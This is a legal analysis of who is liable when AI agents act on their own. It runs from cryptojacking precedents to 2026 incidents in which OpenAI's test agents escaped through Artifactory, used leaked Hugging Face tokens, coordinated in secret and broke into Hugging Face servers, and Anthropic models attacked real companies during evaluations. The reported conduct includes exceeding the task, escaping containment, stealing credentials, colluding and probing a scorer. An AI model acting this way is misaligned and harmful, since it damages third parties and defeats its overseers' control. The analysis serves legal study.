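Most of the criminal liability in these cases depends on someone having chosen to mine. Parks was guilty because he lied to get computing. A developer that rents GPUs to train an agent, and says so, has deceived nobody, even if the agent later uses them to mine. The developer could still commit fraud afterwards if the provider asks about strange traffic and an engineer knowingly gives a false answer to keep the machines running, as Parks did when his providers asked questions.

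An agent that deceives a provider on its own, for example by opening accounts under invented names, is a harder case. This is plausible, since one of OpenAI's models has already tried to use throwaway email accounts. The provider would have lost computing resources through deception, as Parks' providers did, but a prosecutor could not name a person who intended it. The provider would probably do better with a civil claim against the developer.

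Section 477.2 creates a similar difficulty in Australia. Khoo knew that he had no permission to alter CSIRO's data, whereas engineers who learn about an agent's mining the next morning did not know at the time. But the case also shows that permission to use a computer for one job does not include permission to mine on it, so a developer whose agent mined on an outsider's server would gain little by showing that the agent had a valid login.

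The NSF case applies best to AI agents, because the agency's remedies never depended on a crime. Staff at the first centre cut the connection before they knew who was responsible. Both centres later froze the accounts of the researcher's whole group, including colleagues nobody had accused. A university team that trains an agent on a publicly funded supercomputer should expect similar treatment if the agent starts mining, and may have to repay the cost. The agency would have more trouble deciding whom to debar, because debarment is meant to keep irresponsible people away from public money, and the leader of a careful team could reasonably object to it.

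A developer would have a defence under the Japanese law even without the Coinhive ruling, since the offence covers only people who store a program for the purpose of running it on somebody else's computer. The ruling might help with a small intrusion, where a court could ask how much the agent slowed the machine down, but people would notice an agent that takes over whole GPUs. The acquittal also relied heavily on the comparison with advertising. Visitors expect a website to make money from them somehow, but the owner of a server has no such expectation about an agent that somebody else is training.

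### A company that blamed its programmer

New Jersey's case against E-Sports Entertainment is the closest of the five to an agent's unplanned mining, because the company said it had not approved the mining. E-Sports ran a competitive video game league. Subscribers paid $6.95 a month and installed an anti-cheating program that gave the company full administrative control of their computers. For about two weeks in April 2013, the program also used subscribers' graphics processors to mine bitcoin while they were away. Help Net Security's *E-sports to pay $1M to settle covert Bitcoin mining complaint* reports the state's allegation that the company had infected thousands of computers. The state put the number at about 14,000 and the value of the bitcoin at about $3,500.

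The company said it had tested mining on the accounts of two administrators who had agreed to it, according to the BBC's *Games network used to 'mine' Bitcoins illegally*. It said it dropped the idea on 13 April, but one employee carried on "for his own personal gain". Craig Levine, a co-founder, said the employee had acted "on his own and without authorization", according to GamesRadar's *Gaming league's client forced PCs to mine Bitcoins*. The company dismissed the employee. Its explanation had changed, since another co-founder, Eric Thunberg, had at first suggested that the code was an April Fools' joke gone wrong, according to PCGamesN.

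The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* (2013) gave a different account. It alleged that Thunberg supervised the programmer, Sean Hunczak, and let him develop and test the mining code on company time. It also alleged that Hunczak then ran the code on customers' machines, sold the coins and put the money into his own bank account. bit-tech's *E-Sports company fined over Bitcoin malware* summarised the state's position as one in which Thunberg knew of and consented to the code's insertion. The factual allegations are slightly more careful, stating that Thunberg authorised the development and testing and that Hunczak "later" executed the code on customers' machines.

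No court had to choose between these accounts, because in November 2013 the parties agreed to consent judgments, which are settlements that a court enters as orders. E-Sports accepted liability for $1 million but had to pay only $325,000 if it and Thunberg complied with the terms for ten years. The $325,000 consisted of a penalty of about $206,000, about $19,000 for the state's legal and investigative costs, and $100,000 for consumer privacy work. None of it was set aside for the customers, although they kept their right to sue. Thunberg would owe up to $150,000 only if the company failed to pay. Hunczak settled separately for $60,000, of which the state suspended $40,000. E-Sports and Thunberg denied the allegations, Hunczak made no admission, and the judgments cannot serve as precedent in other disputes.

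E-Sports is weak authority for holding a company liable for mining it never approved, because the state alleged that a co-founder had approved part of the mining. The settlement also covered a second piece of code, which tracked what subscribers ran on their computers even when they were not using the service. Thunberg had allegedly approved that code before its release. The settlement did not divide the money between the two, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the mining.

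The state's legal theories are more useful here than the result. The state alleged that the defendants had accessed computers without authorisation in a way that was "purposeful or knowing", which would be hard to prove against a developer whose agent mined cryptocurrency unprompted. Under New Jersey's consumer fraud law, it also alleged that E-Sports had taken full control of its customers' computers without adequate limits on its staff, and had failed to supervise, review or record the updates they sent out. These consumer fraud allegations would need little change if an AI agent had taken Hunczak's place, because they concern a company's failure to check how the broad access it gave was used.

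But the consumer fraud law applies to practices "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". E-Sports' victims were its subscribers. The victims of an agent under training have usually bought nothing from the developer, so they may be unable to use the theory that requires the least proof of intent. A state would have a better argument if the agent got into the computers of people who had already paid for the developer's other products.

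An employer can sometimes avoid vicarious liability by showing that an employee was pursuing purely private ends, and Hunczak's personal bank account would have helped E-Sports argue this. A developer cannot make that argument about its agent, because the agent has no private life and acts only within a run the developer started. An agent is not an employee, but the comparison suggests that "it acted on its own" is a less natural excuse for software than for a dishonest programmer.

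New Jersey also pursued people who supplied mining code. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote Tidbit for a programming contest in November 2013. It was meant to let websites mine bitcoin on visitors' computers instead of showing them advertisements. The New Jersey Attorney General said an investigator had found the code active on at least three websites in the state, and faulted its developer for supplying it with no way to control or review its use. EFF (2015), the digital rights group that represented the student Jeremy Rubin, replied that the mining function had never worked and that nobody had mined a single bitcoin. A consent order ended the investigation in 2015. The dispute shows that a regulator may investigate poor controls even when there are no coins to recover. But the students wrote Tidbit to mine, so this case also involved a deliberate choice.

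### Who owns the coins

Mining software sends its earnings to an address that a person or program gives it. Anyone with the private key for that address, a long secret number, can spend the coins. An agent might create an address and store the key in a file, but it cannot own the coins because it has no legal personality. If it stored the only copy of the key in a sandbox that the developer then deleted, probably nobody can spend the coins. If it copied an address from an example on the web, the coins have gone to a stranger.

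None of these cases produced a contested ruling on who owns mined coins. The NSF inspector general came closest to a theory of ownership by recommending that the agency treat the researcher's bitcoins as "program income", a term in US grant rules for money that a funded project earns. On this view, the coins counted as the project's earnings because public money had paid for the computing, even though the researcher did the mining and nobody at NSF had wanted it. The same reasoning would apply equally well to coins that an AI agent mined on a grant-funded machine.

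Without a grant, the right to the coins probably depends on whose machines mined them. A developer whose agent mines on the developer's own hardware has a good claim, since it paid for everything that went into the coins. If the developer rented the hardware and paid in full for the hours, the provider has little loss for the coins to compensate. A provider that is still owed money has a stronger claim to them, though mainly as a way to collect the debt.

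An outsider whose server an agent took over has the best claim against the developer. Common-law courts generally require a person to give back a benefit obtained at someone else's expense without a legal basis, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A recipient who spent the money in good faith may have a defence. One who knew where it came from usually does not, and may also have to hand over any profit made with it. With an asset like bitcoin, that profit can be much larger than the original sum.

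Keeping the coins after discovering the mining makes the developer's position worse. Until someone notices the mining, the developer can truthfully say that nobody there knew. After that, its staff decide what happens to the coins, and if they sell them for the company's benefit, it becomes much harder to argue that the mining was unwanted. A claimant might also argue ratification, the rule that someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an act done in their name adopts the act as their own. That rule was made for human agents, and a court might refuse to apply it to software.

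Keeping the coins would not normally make the earlier mining a crime, because the offence requires a guilty state of mind at the time of the act. A money laundering charge, like the one Parks originally faced, requires proceeds of a crime, and there may have been no crime if nobody intended or knew about the mining. But if engineers see the alert and let the agent keep mining because they want the coins, they have chosen to mine, and from then on the developer starts to look like the defendants in the older cases.

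The Register (2013) reports that E-Sports put $3,700, the company's own estimate of the coins' value, into a prize pot for its players and gave $7,427.10 to the American Cancer Society. New Jersey pursued the company anyway. Neither gift repaid the people whose computers and electricity had produced the coins. A developer would do better to keep the coins unsold in a separate wallet and offer them to the owners of the machines. Hunczak sold his roughly 30 bitcoins at once, and bit-tech calculated that they would have been worth about £10,800 by November 2013.

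## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: computer misuse law in the United States

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted this or to have noticed it while it was happening, unlike in cryptojacking, where somebody had always chosen to mine. Congress passed the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), in 1986 with human intruders in mind. Intent is therefore the main obstacle to a prosecution, and would also be the main obstacle to a civil suit by Hugging Face under the Act.

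The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI's agents had already misused other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, when related models were in training. No claim, charge, fine or settlement over the break-in had become public by December 2026.

### From a borrowed token to a break-in

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that it had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the JFrog product behind OpenAI's internal package service, and failed. On 13 May, an agent in a different training run, which allowed some web access, searched Hugging Face for a missing file using somebody else's access token. An access token works like a password, and this one had already leaked onto the public internet.

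By 26 May, agents had found a way through Artifactory to the open internet. The same day, agents in a separate research workload found six more leaked tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay their traffic. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and saw agents using internet access they were not supposed to have. OpenAI has found no link between the relay episode and the July intrusion.

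The next warnings came from ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into practice software. On 26 June, agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the following day. Responders found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

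It continued until 4 July, when the agents' heavy use caused an Artifactory outage. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. On 6 July, they told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

Early on 8 July, agents reached the open internet again. The next day they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud firm Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found fourteen working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one server and copied four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause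 investigations* puts the total at about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its role only after an alert on 19 July about suspicious activity inside its network. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July and added a week later that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026).

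OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working alone had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible as written. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

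Two of these findings matter for liability. The instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its practice target, which supports OpenAI's position that nobody asked for the attack. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI tools to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and warned that those tools made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the published version, but the investigators were satisfied that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from redactions they pointed out.

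### Whether anyone "accessed" Hugging Face

Most CFAA offences involve access "without authorization" to a "protected computer", a term that covers almost any machine connected to the internet. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test under the Act is whether a person may enter a system or a part of it, whatever their motive. The researcher who mined bitcoin on publicly funded supercomputers with his own login could have made a similar argument.

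That argument would not help OpenAI much. As a customer, it was entitled to use parts of Hugging Face's site, but its agents got in through other people's accounts and then entered internal servers closed to all customers. A leaked token does not give strangers permission to use an account, just as a key left in a front door does not invite them into the house. The application on Modal is a slightly closer case, since anyone could reach it without logging in. But the agents exploited a flaw to take control of the container it ran in, and Modal's customer had not given the public permission to control the container.

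It is less obvious who accessed the computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a version of this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on.

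The appeals court vacated that order on 4 August. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*), so the shopper was the person who accessed Amazon. The browser's design also mattered. It runs on the shopper's own machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity, which sends back instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

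Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The judges had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and had sent the case back to the district court, where it continues.

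Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note, suggests that the decision may give AI developers some protection. That protection is less certain for a developer whose agent is still in training or testing. Perplexity could point to a shopper who was using its agent, whereas OpenAI set the tasks, started the runs and operated the machines that its agents worked from. Hugging Face found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. If the person behind the tool is the one who accesses a computer, that person here is OpenAI, since the Act's definition of a person includes companies.

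OpenAI could reply that there was no such person. The judges stressed that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user, a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), whereas OpenAI's agents went against their instructions. OpenAI could argue that a tool that does something nobody asked for has no user, so nobody accessed anything. The argument fits the wording of the Act, but it would reward developers for losing control of their agents, and a court would probably look for a way around it. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide this question. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the ruling as the first on its question and as limited to the facts presented. The ruling also would not bind a federal court in New York, where Hugging Face has its headquarters.

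### The state of mind each offence requires

OpenAI would have a strong defence even if it conceded every point about access, because every CFAA offence that might apply also requires proof of what a person knew or intended.

| Provision | State of mind | Result | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access | Someone obtains information | No person is known to have intended the access |
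| § 1030(a)(4) | Knowledge and intent to defraud | The fraud yields something of value | No person planned a fraud |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command, and intending damage | Damage | No person intended damage |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access, and recklessness about damage | Damage | Recklessness may be provable, but the access must still be intentional |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access | Damage and loss | The same problem with access |

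The recklessness offence has attracted the most attention. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that it gives a prosecutor a plausible case. OpenAI told a very capable model to exploit software, turned off its safeguards and left it one indirect link to the outside world. A jury might well call that reckless. But recklessness in this offence relates to the damage, and the prosecutor must first prove that the access was intentional. A developer that lets an agent into a stranger's server, however carelessly, has not intended to enter it.

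Damage is a smaller obstacle. The Act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The agents changed a private repository and ran their own programs on production servers, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they had compromised. Together, these effects probably meet the definition. Courts have disagreed about whether copying data is damage in itself, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

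According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), commentators generally think OpenAI probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because no human decided to break in. A prosecutor who disagreed could try to prove intent in four main ways.

The oldest case is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to spread without drawing attention, but it copied itself faster than he expected and crashed machines around the country. The appeals court upheld his conviction under an earlier version of the damage offence. It held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the harm. He received probation, community service and a fine.

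Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* because the program did its damage without further direction from its creator. The case does defeat the argument that a defendant must have directed each step. But Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no right to use, so releasing it was evidence that he intended the access. OpenAI's evaluators wanted their agents to break into practice software that OpenAI had supplied. A prosecutor could not rely on transferred intent, the rule that can convict a man who shoots at one person and hits another. That rule requires the defendant to have intended a wrong, and it is not wrong for a company to break into its own practice software.

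Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a claim to proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged a car. Porsche had deliberately sent the update, though it had not intended the damage, whereas OpenAI had not deliberately sent its agents to Hugging Face.

A second route is wilful blindness, the rule that a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. The Supreme Court set the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Recklessness is not enough, because the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's note, suggests that the rule could apply to an organisation that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents get their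 results.

OpenAI had three warnings before it resumed evaluations on 7 July: the internal team's sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover discovered on 5 July. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But these warnings were mostly about its own network and agents reaching the internet. The use of Hugging Face tokens in May was closer to what happened later, and a prosecutor would want to know whether any employee noticed it at the time, which OpenAI has not said.

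The second half of the test is even harder to meet. OpenAI's staff investigated the June and July alerts, took Artifactory offline and reported the flaw to JFrog, which people avoiding the truth do not usually do. The best evidence against the company is that it did not run its software for monitoring agents' reasoning on these evaluations, although it used the software on much of its other work. That gap looks more like an oversight than a decision not to know, but an email arguing against monitoring because of what it might reveal would change that. Even then, a defendant would argue that wilful blindness, which can substitute for knowledge, cannot substitute for the intention that the access offences require.

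The third route is to combine what different employees knew. An American company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors cannot use that rule if no single employee had the necessary state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to combine what several employees knew about a customer's cash withdrawals and treat it as the bank's knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court refused to let the government prove knowledge this way.

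OpenAI has explained that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had identified it on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using it a month earlier. The *Bank of New England* approach would hurt OpenAI here because it combines employees' knowledge, so the company would have known in early July that its agents were cooperating, reaching the internet and taking over internal services. It still would not have known that they would break into Hugging Face, and knowing of a danger falls well short of intending to bring it about.

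The last route relies on the running text that reasoning models produce as they work, some of which OpenAI published. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked token, and that this was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. It then continued because the goal was a solution. If a human employee had written this, it would be close to a confession, and a court could treat the employee's knowledge as the company's.

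Courts have no such rule for software. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement, a standard statement of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The prosecutor needs *Amazon v. Perplexity* to show that OpenAI did the accessing, but would then struggle to rely on what the agent knew after arguing that it is a mere tool. The agents also did not all agree, since some refused to take part and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

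The text would matter much more if a person had read it in time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An engineer who read such an alert and let the run continue would know what the agents were doing, and a jury could find that the engineer intended it. Better monitoring makes a crime easier to prove against people who ignore its alerts. A developer that doesn't monitor its agents is no safer, because a claimant in a negligence case would look for that failure.

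### What the executive order asks of prosecutors

On 2 June 2026, about five weeks before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Cohen and colleagues, it directs the Attorney General to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for later use in a crime or for another unlawful purpose.

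The order sets priorities for prosecutors. It does not add an offence or remove the need to prove intent, as Alston & Bird point out. Its wording also fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than a developer who loses control of one. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless see greater risk for companies that test agents with reduced safeguards, and advise them to record each decision to remove a safeguard and the reasons for it. Such a record could show that a company took care, but it could also show that the company knew the risk, so it helps only if the precautions were good.

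Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had identified the agents, and according to The Decoder it had contacted the FBI. The absence of charges does not settle what the law is, because prosecutors can decline a case for many reasons. Techdirt quotes speculation by the news site TechCrunch that they might have been more willing to prosecute if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

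### A civil claim and the $5,000 threshold

Hugging Face could sue without waiting for a prosecutor, because section 1030(g) of the CFAA allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue the violator within two years. The plaintiff must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a one-year period. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to the intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. Lost revenue counts only if the intrusion interrupted a service.

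Hugging Face has not published a figure for its loss, so the hours and hourly rate here are invented. If its staff spent 60 hours on the response at $120 an hour, the loss would be $7,200, which is above the $5,000 threshold. At that rate, 42 hours of work, or $5,040, would also exceed it.

A defendant would look closely at how staff spent those hours. Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials, which plainly counts. It also added new controls to its clusters and improved its alerts, and OpenAI could argue that this work went beyond restoring the system. If 25 of the 60 hours went on improvements, the remaining 35 would come to $4,200, which is below the $5,000 minimum, and the claim would fail. Hugging Face is unlikely to have this problem in practice, because its teams worked around the clock and it hired outside forensic specialists, whose fees alone could exceed that minimum.

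The threshold is harder to meet for the people whose tokens the agents used. Someone who spends two hours replacing a token and checking an account loses $240 at the same rate. The Act allows different people's losses to be combined, but even if all fourteen credentials found on 10 July belonged to different people, the total would be $3,360. They would also have to explain why their tokens were on the public internet.

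If a claim rests on the $5,000 threshold, the claimant can recover only economic losses. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences against such attacks. He made the request outside any lawsuit, and a court could not award that much under the CFAA unless Hugging Face proved losses on that scale.

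In a civil suit, Hugging Face would have to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. But section 1030(g) requires a violation of the Act, so Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI intended the access. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not make up for a lack of intent.

A claimant cannot get round this by alleging carelessness, because carelessness does not violate the CFAA. The same section also bars any claim under it for the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A complaint that OpenAI trained its model badly or built a weak sandbox comes close to that description. Hugging Face could object instead to how OpenAI ran the tests, in particular to its decision to resume them on 7 July. The bar might not apply to that complaint,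 but it would still be an allegation of carelessness.

California's computer crime statute is a little more favourable to Hugging Face. It has no $5,000 threshold, and it covers a person who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed without permission, so Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI did the accessing itself. But proving that OpenAI acted knowingly would depend on the same evidence about what its staff understood in early July. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the claims under the two statutes failed together.

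Negligence and contract claims do not depend on intent. The CFAA's bar applies only to claims under the Act, so Hugging Face could still sue for ordinary negligence. Unlike most victims of a stray agent, it may also have a contract claim, because OpenAI was a customer and had presumably accepted its terms of service. If those terms forbid users to attack the platform or use other people's accounts, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI broke them, although OpenAI would answer that its own account played no part in the attack.

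### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

The agents also did a lot of damage inside OpenAI. Besides the outage on 4 July, they planted an altered software package in Artifactory from 9 July onwards, though OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it. On 19 July, agents in several evaluation runs gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

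The cleanup took more than 60 hours. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster. OpenAI also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August. The delay may have cost more than everything else, though OpenAI gave no figure.

OpenAI has nobody to sue under the CFAA for its agents' access to its own systems. It owned or rented those systems, so it was entitled to decide who could use them. Under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, OpenAI itself accessed them, because the agents were its own. For the same reason, a prosecutor would struggle to present the episode as a crime against OpenAI.

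Others might complain on narrower grounds. The cloud provider that hosted the cluster could rely on its contract if the agents broke its rules or harmed another customer. OpenAI's customers have little to complain about, since the company found no effect on their data or its products. Investors could accuse the directors of ignoring warnings, but the law of Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, generally requires proof that directors consciously failed to oversee the business. The warnings reached on-call staff, but no public evidence shows that they reached the board before the break-in. An insurer might pay for some of the recovery work, depending on whether the policy counts an intrusion by the policyholder's own software as unauthorised access.

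JFrog is the obvious company for OpenAI to sue over its losses, because flaws in Artifactory gave the agents both administrator rights and a way to the internet. The CFAA bars claims over negligently designed software, so OpenAI's main recourse would be its contract with JFrog. In business software licences, vendors typically promise little about security, exclude indirect losses such as delayed research, and cap their liability at roughly what the customer has paid. If JFrog's licence follows this pattern, OpenAI might recover some fees. A negligence claim would probably not recover more, since courts usually hold two businesses to their contract when the loss is purely financial.

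JFrog would also have a good defence on the facts. Artifactory stores and delivers software packages, but OpenAI relied on it as part of the barrier around some of the world's most capable hacking agents. Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory was not specifically designed to keep its users' activity separate, so the message board did not depend on a flaw in the software. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials, which the agents used to gain administrator rights, and it kept the evaluation running after the alert of 27 June. On 19 July, the agents escaped from Artifactory onto the underlying machine through a publicly known flaw in Linux, for which JFrog was not responsible.

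OpenAI's strongest reply concerns the token flaw that agents exploited on 26 June, when Artifactory accepted a forged credential with an invalid signature and issued a valid one with administrator rights. Checking signatures is a basic function of any login system, and a customer is entitled to expect it to work, whoever attacks the system. That might persuade a court that JFrog had been careless, but it would not remove a liability cap that OpenAI had agreed to. It also would not account for anything that happened after 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations knowing that its agents could defeat Artifactory.

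## Anthropic's evaluations: negligence and an outside testing firm

Negligence does not require intent, so it may help victims whose claims would fail under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Some of the best-documented facts for such a claim come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments, so a claimant would have two possible defendants.

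The models were being evaluated, not trained. In August, a reporter for The Record asked the companies whether any victim was considering legal action, and none answered (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). No claim, charge, fine or settlement had become public by December 2026.

### What happened in the tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

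OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found six runs in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into more of the company's systems. In the sixth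 run, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The model stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that reading and said it now thought the models had explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had altered the first company's records and deleted a user's account.

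The September assessment added a fourth incident, which the original search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The model then took over an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as serious.

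Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its clients. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to "human oversight", because the company's usual check for real companies had missed a little-known website. It adds that the website lacked common security practices, and that such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations. OpenAI learned from Irregular on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website that shared its name with a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). Meta blamed its model's intrusion on a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

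The companies' accounts differ in ways that could affect who pays. OpenAI described only a misconfiguration in the testing environment, whereas Anthropic also described a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which suggests that its own staff may have contributed. Irregular traced the disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic said each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a cause and still be separate. The number of incidents could matter to an insurer because many liability policies set a limit and a deductible for each occurrence.

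### Duty, breach and the price of isolation

American courts generally hold that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care to the people it might foreseeably hurt, including strangers. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) describes negligence as a duty to prevent foreseeable "physical injuries". In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court limited the duty to people within the foreseeable range of the danger. People routinely install software from a public registry, so the owners of the 15 systems would probably fall within that range, even though nobody at Anthropic could have named them in advance. Whether the duty extends to purely financial losses is a harder question.

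Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that isolating a test environment costs $200,000 and that running a series of tests without isolation has a 2% chance of causing a $30 million loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × $30 million = $600,000, three times the cost of isolation, so a developer that doesn't isolate the environment is negligent under the formula.

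That calculation assumes that isolation removes the whole risk. If isolation only cut the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%, it would still be worth the money, because it would prevent 0.015 × $30 million = $450,000 of expected loss. If isolation did remove the whole risk, the developer would avoid liability for negligence only if the likely loss were below $10 million, or the chance of it below about 0.67%.

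Isolation protects a whole series of tests, so the relevant probability is the chance of at least one intrusion anywhere in the series. A defendant would say that 2% is far too high, because Anthropic's search found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or one in every 23,501. But at that rate, 475 runs would carry about a 2% chance of at least one intrusion, and 2,000 runs about 8%. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. These estimates are rough because they treat the runs as independent, although four of the six intrusions hit the same company.

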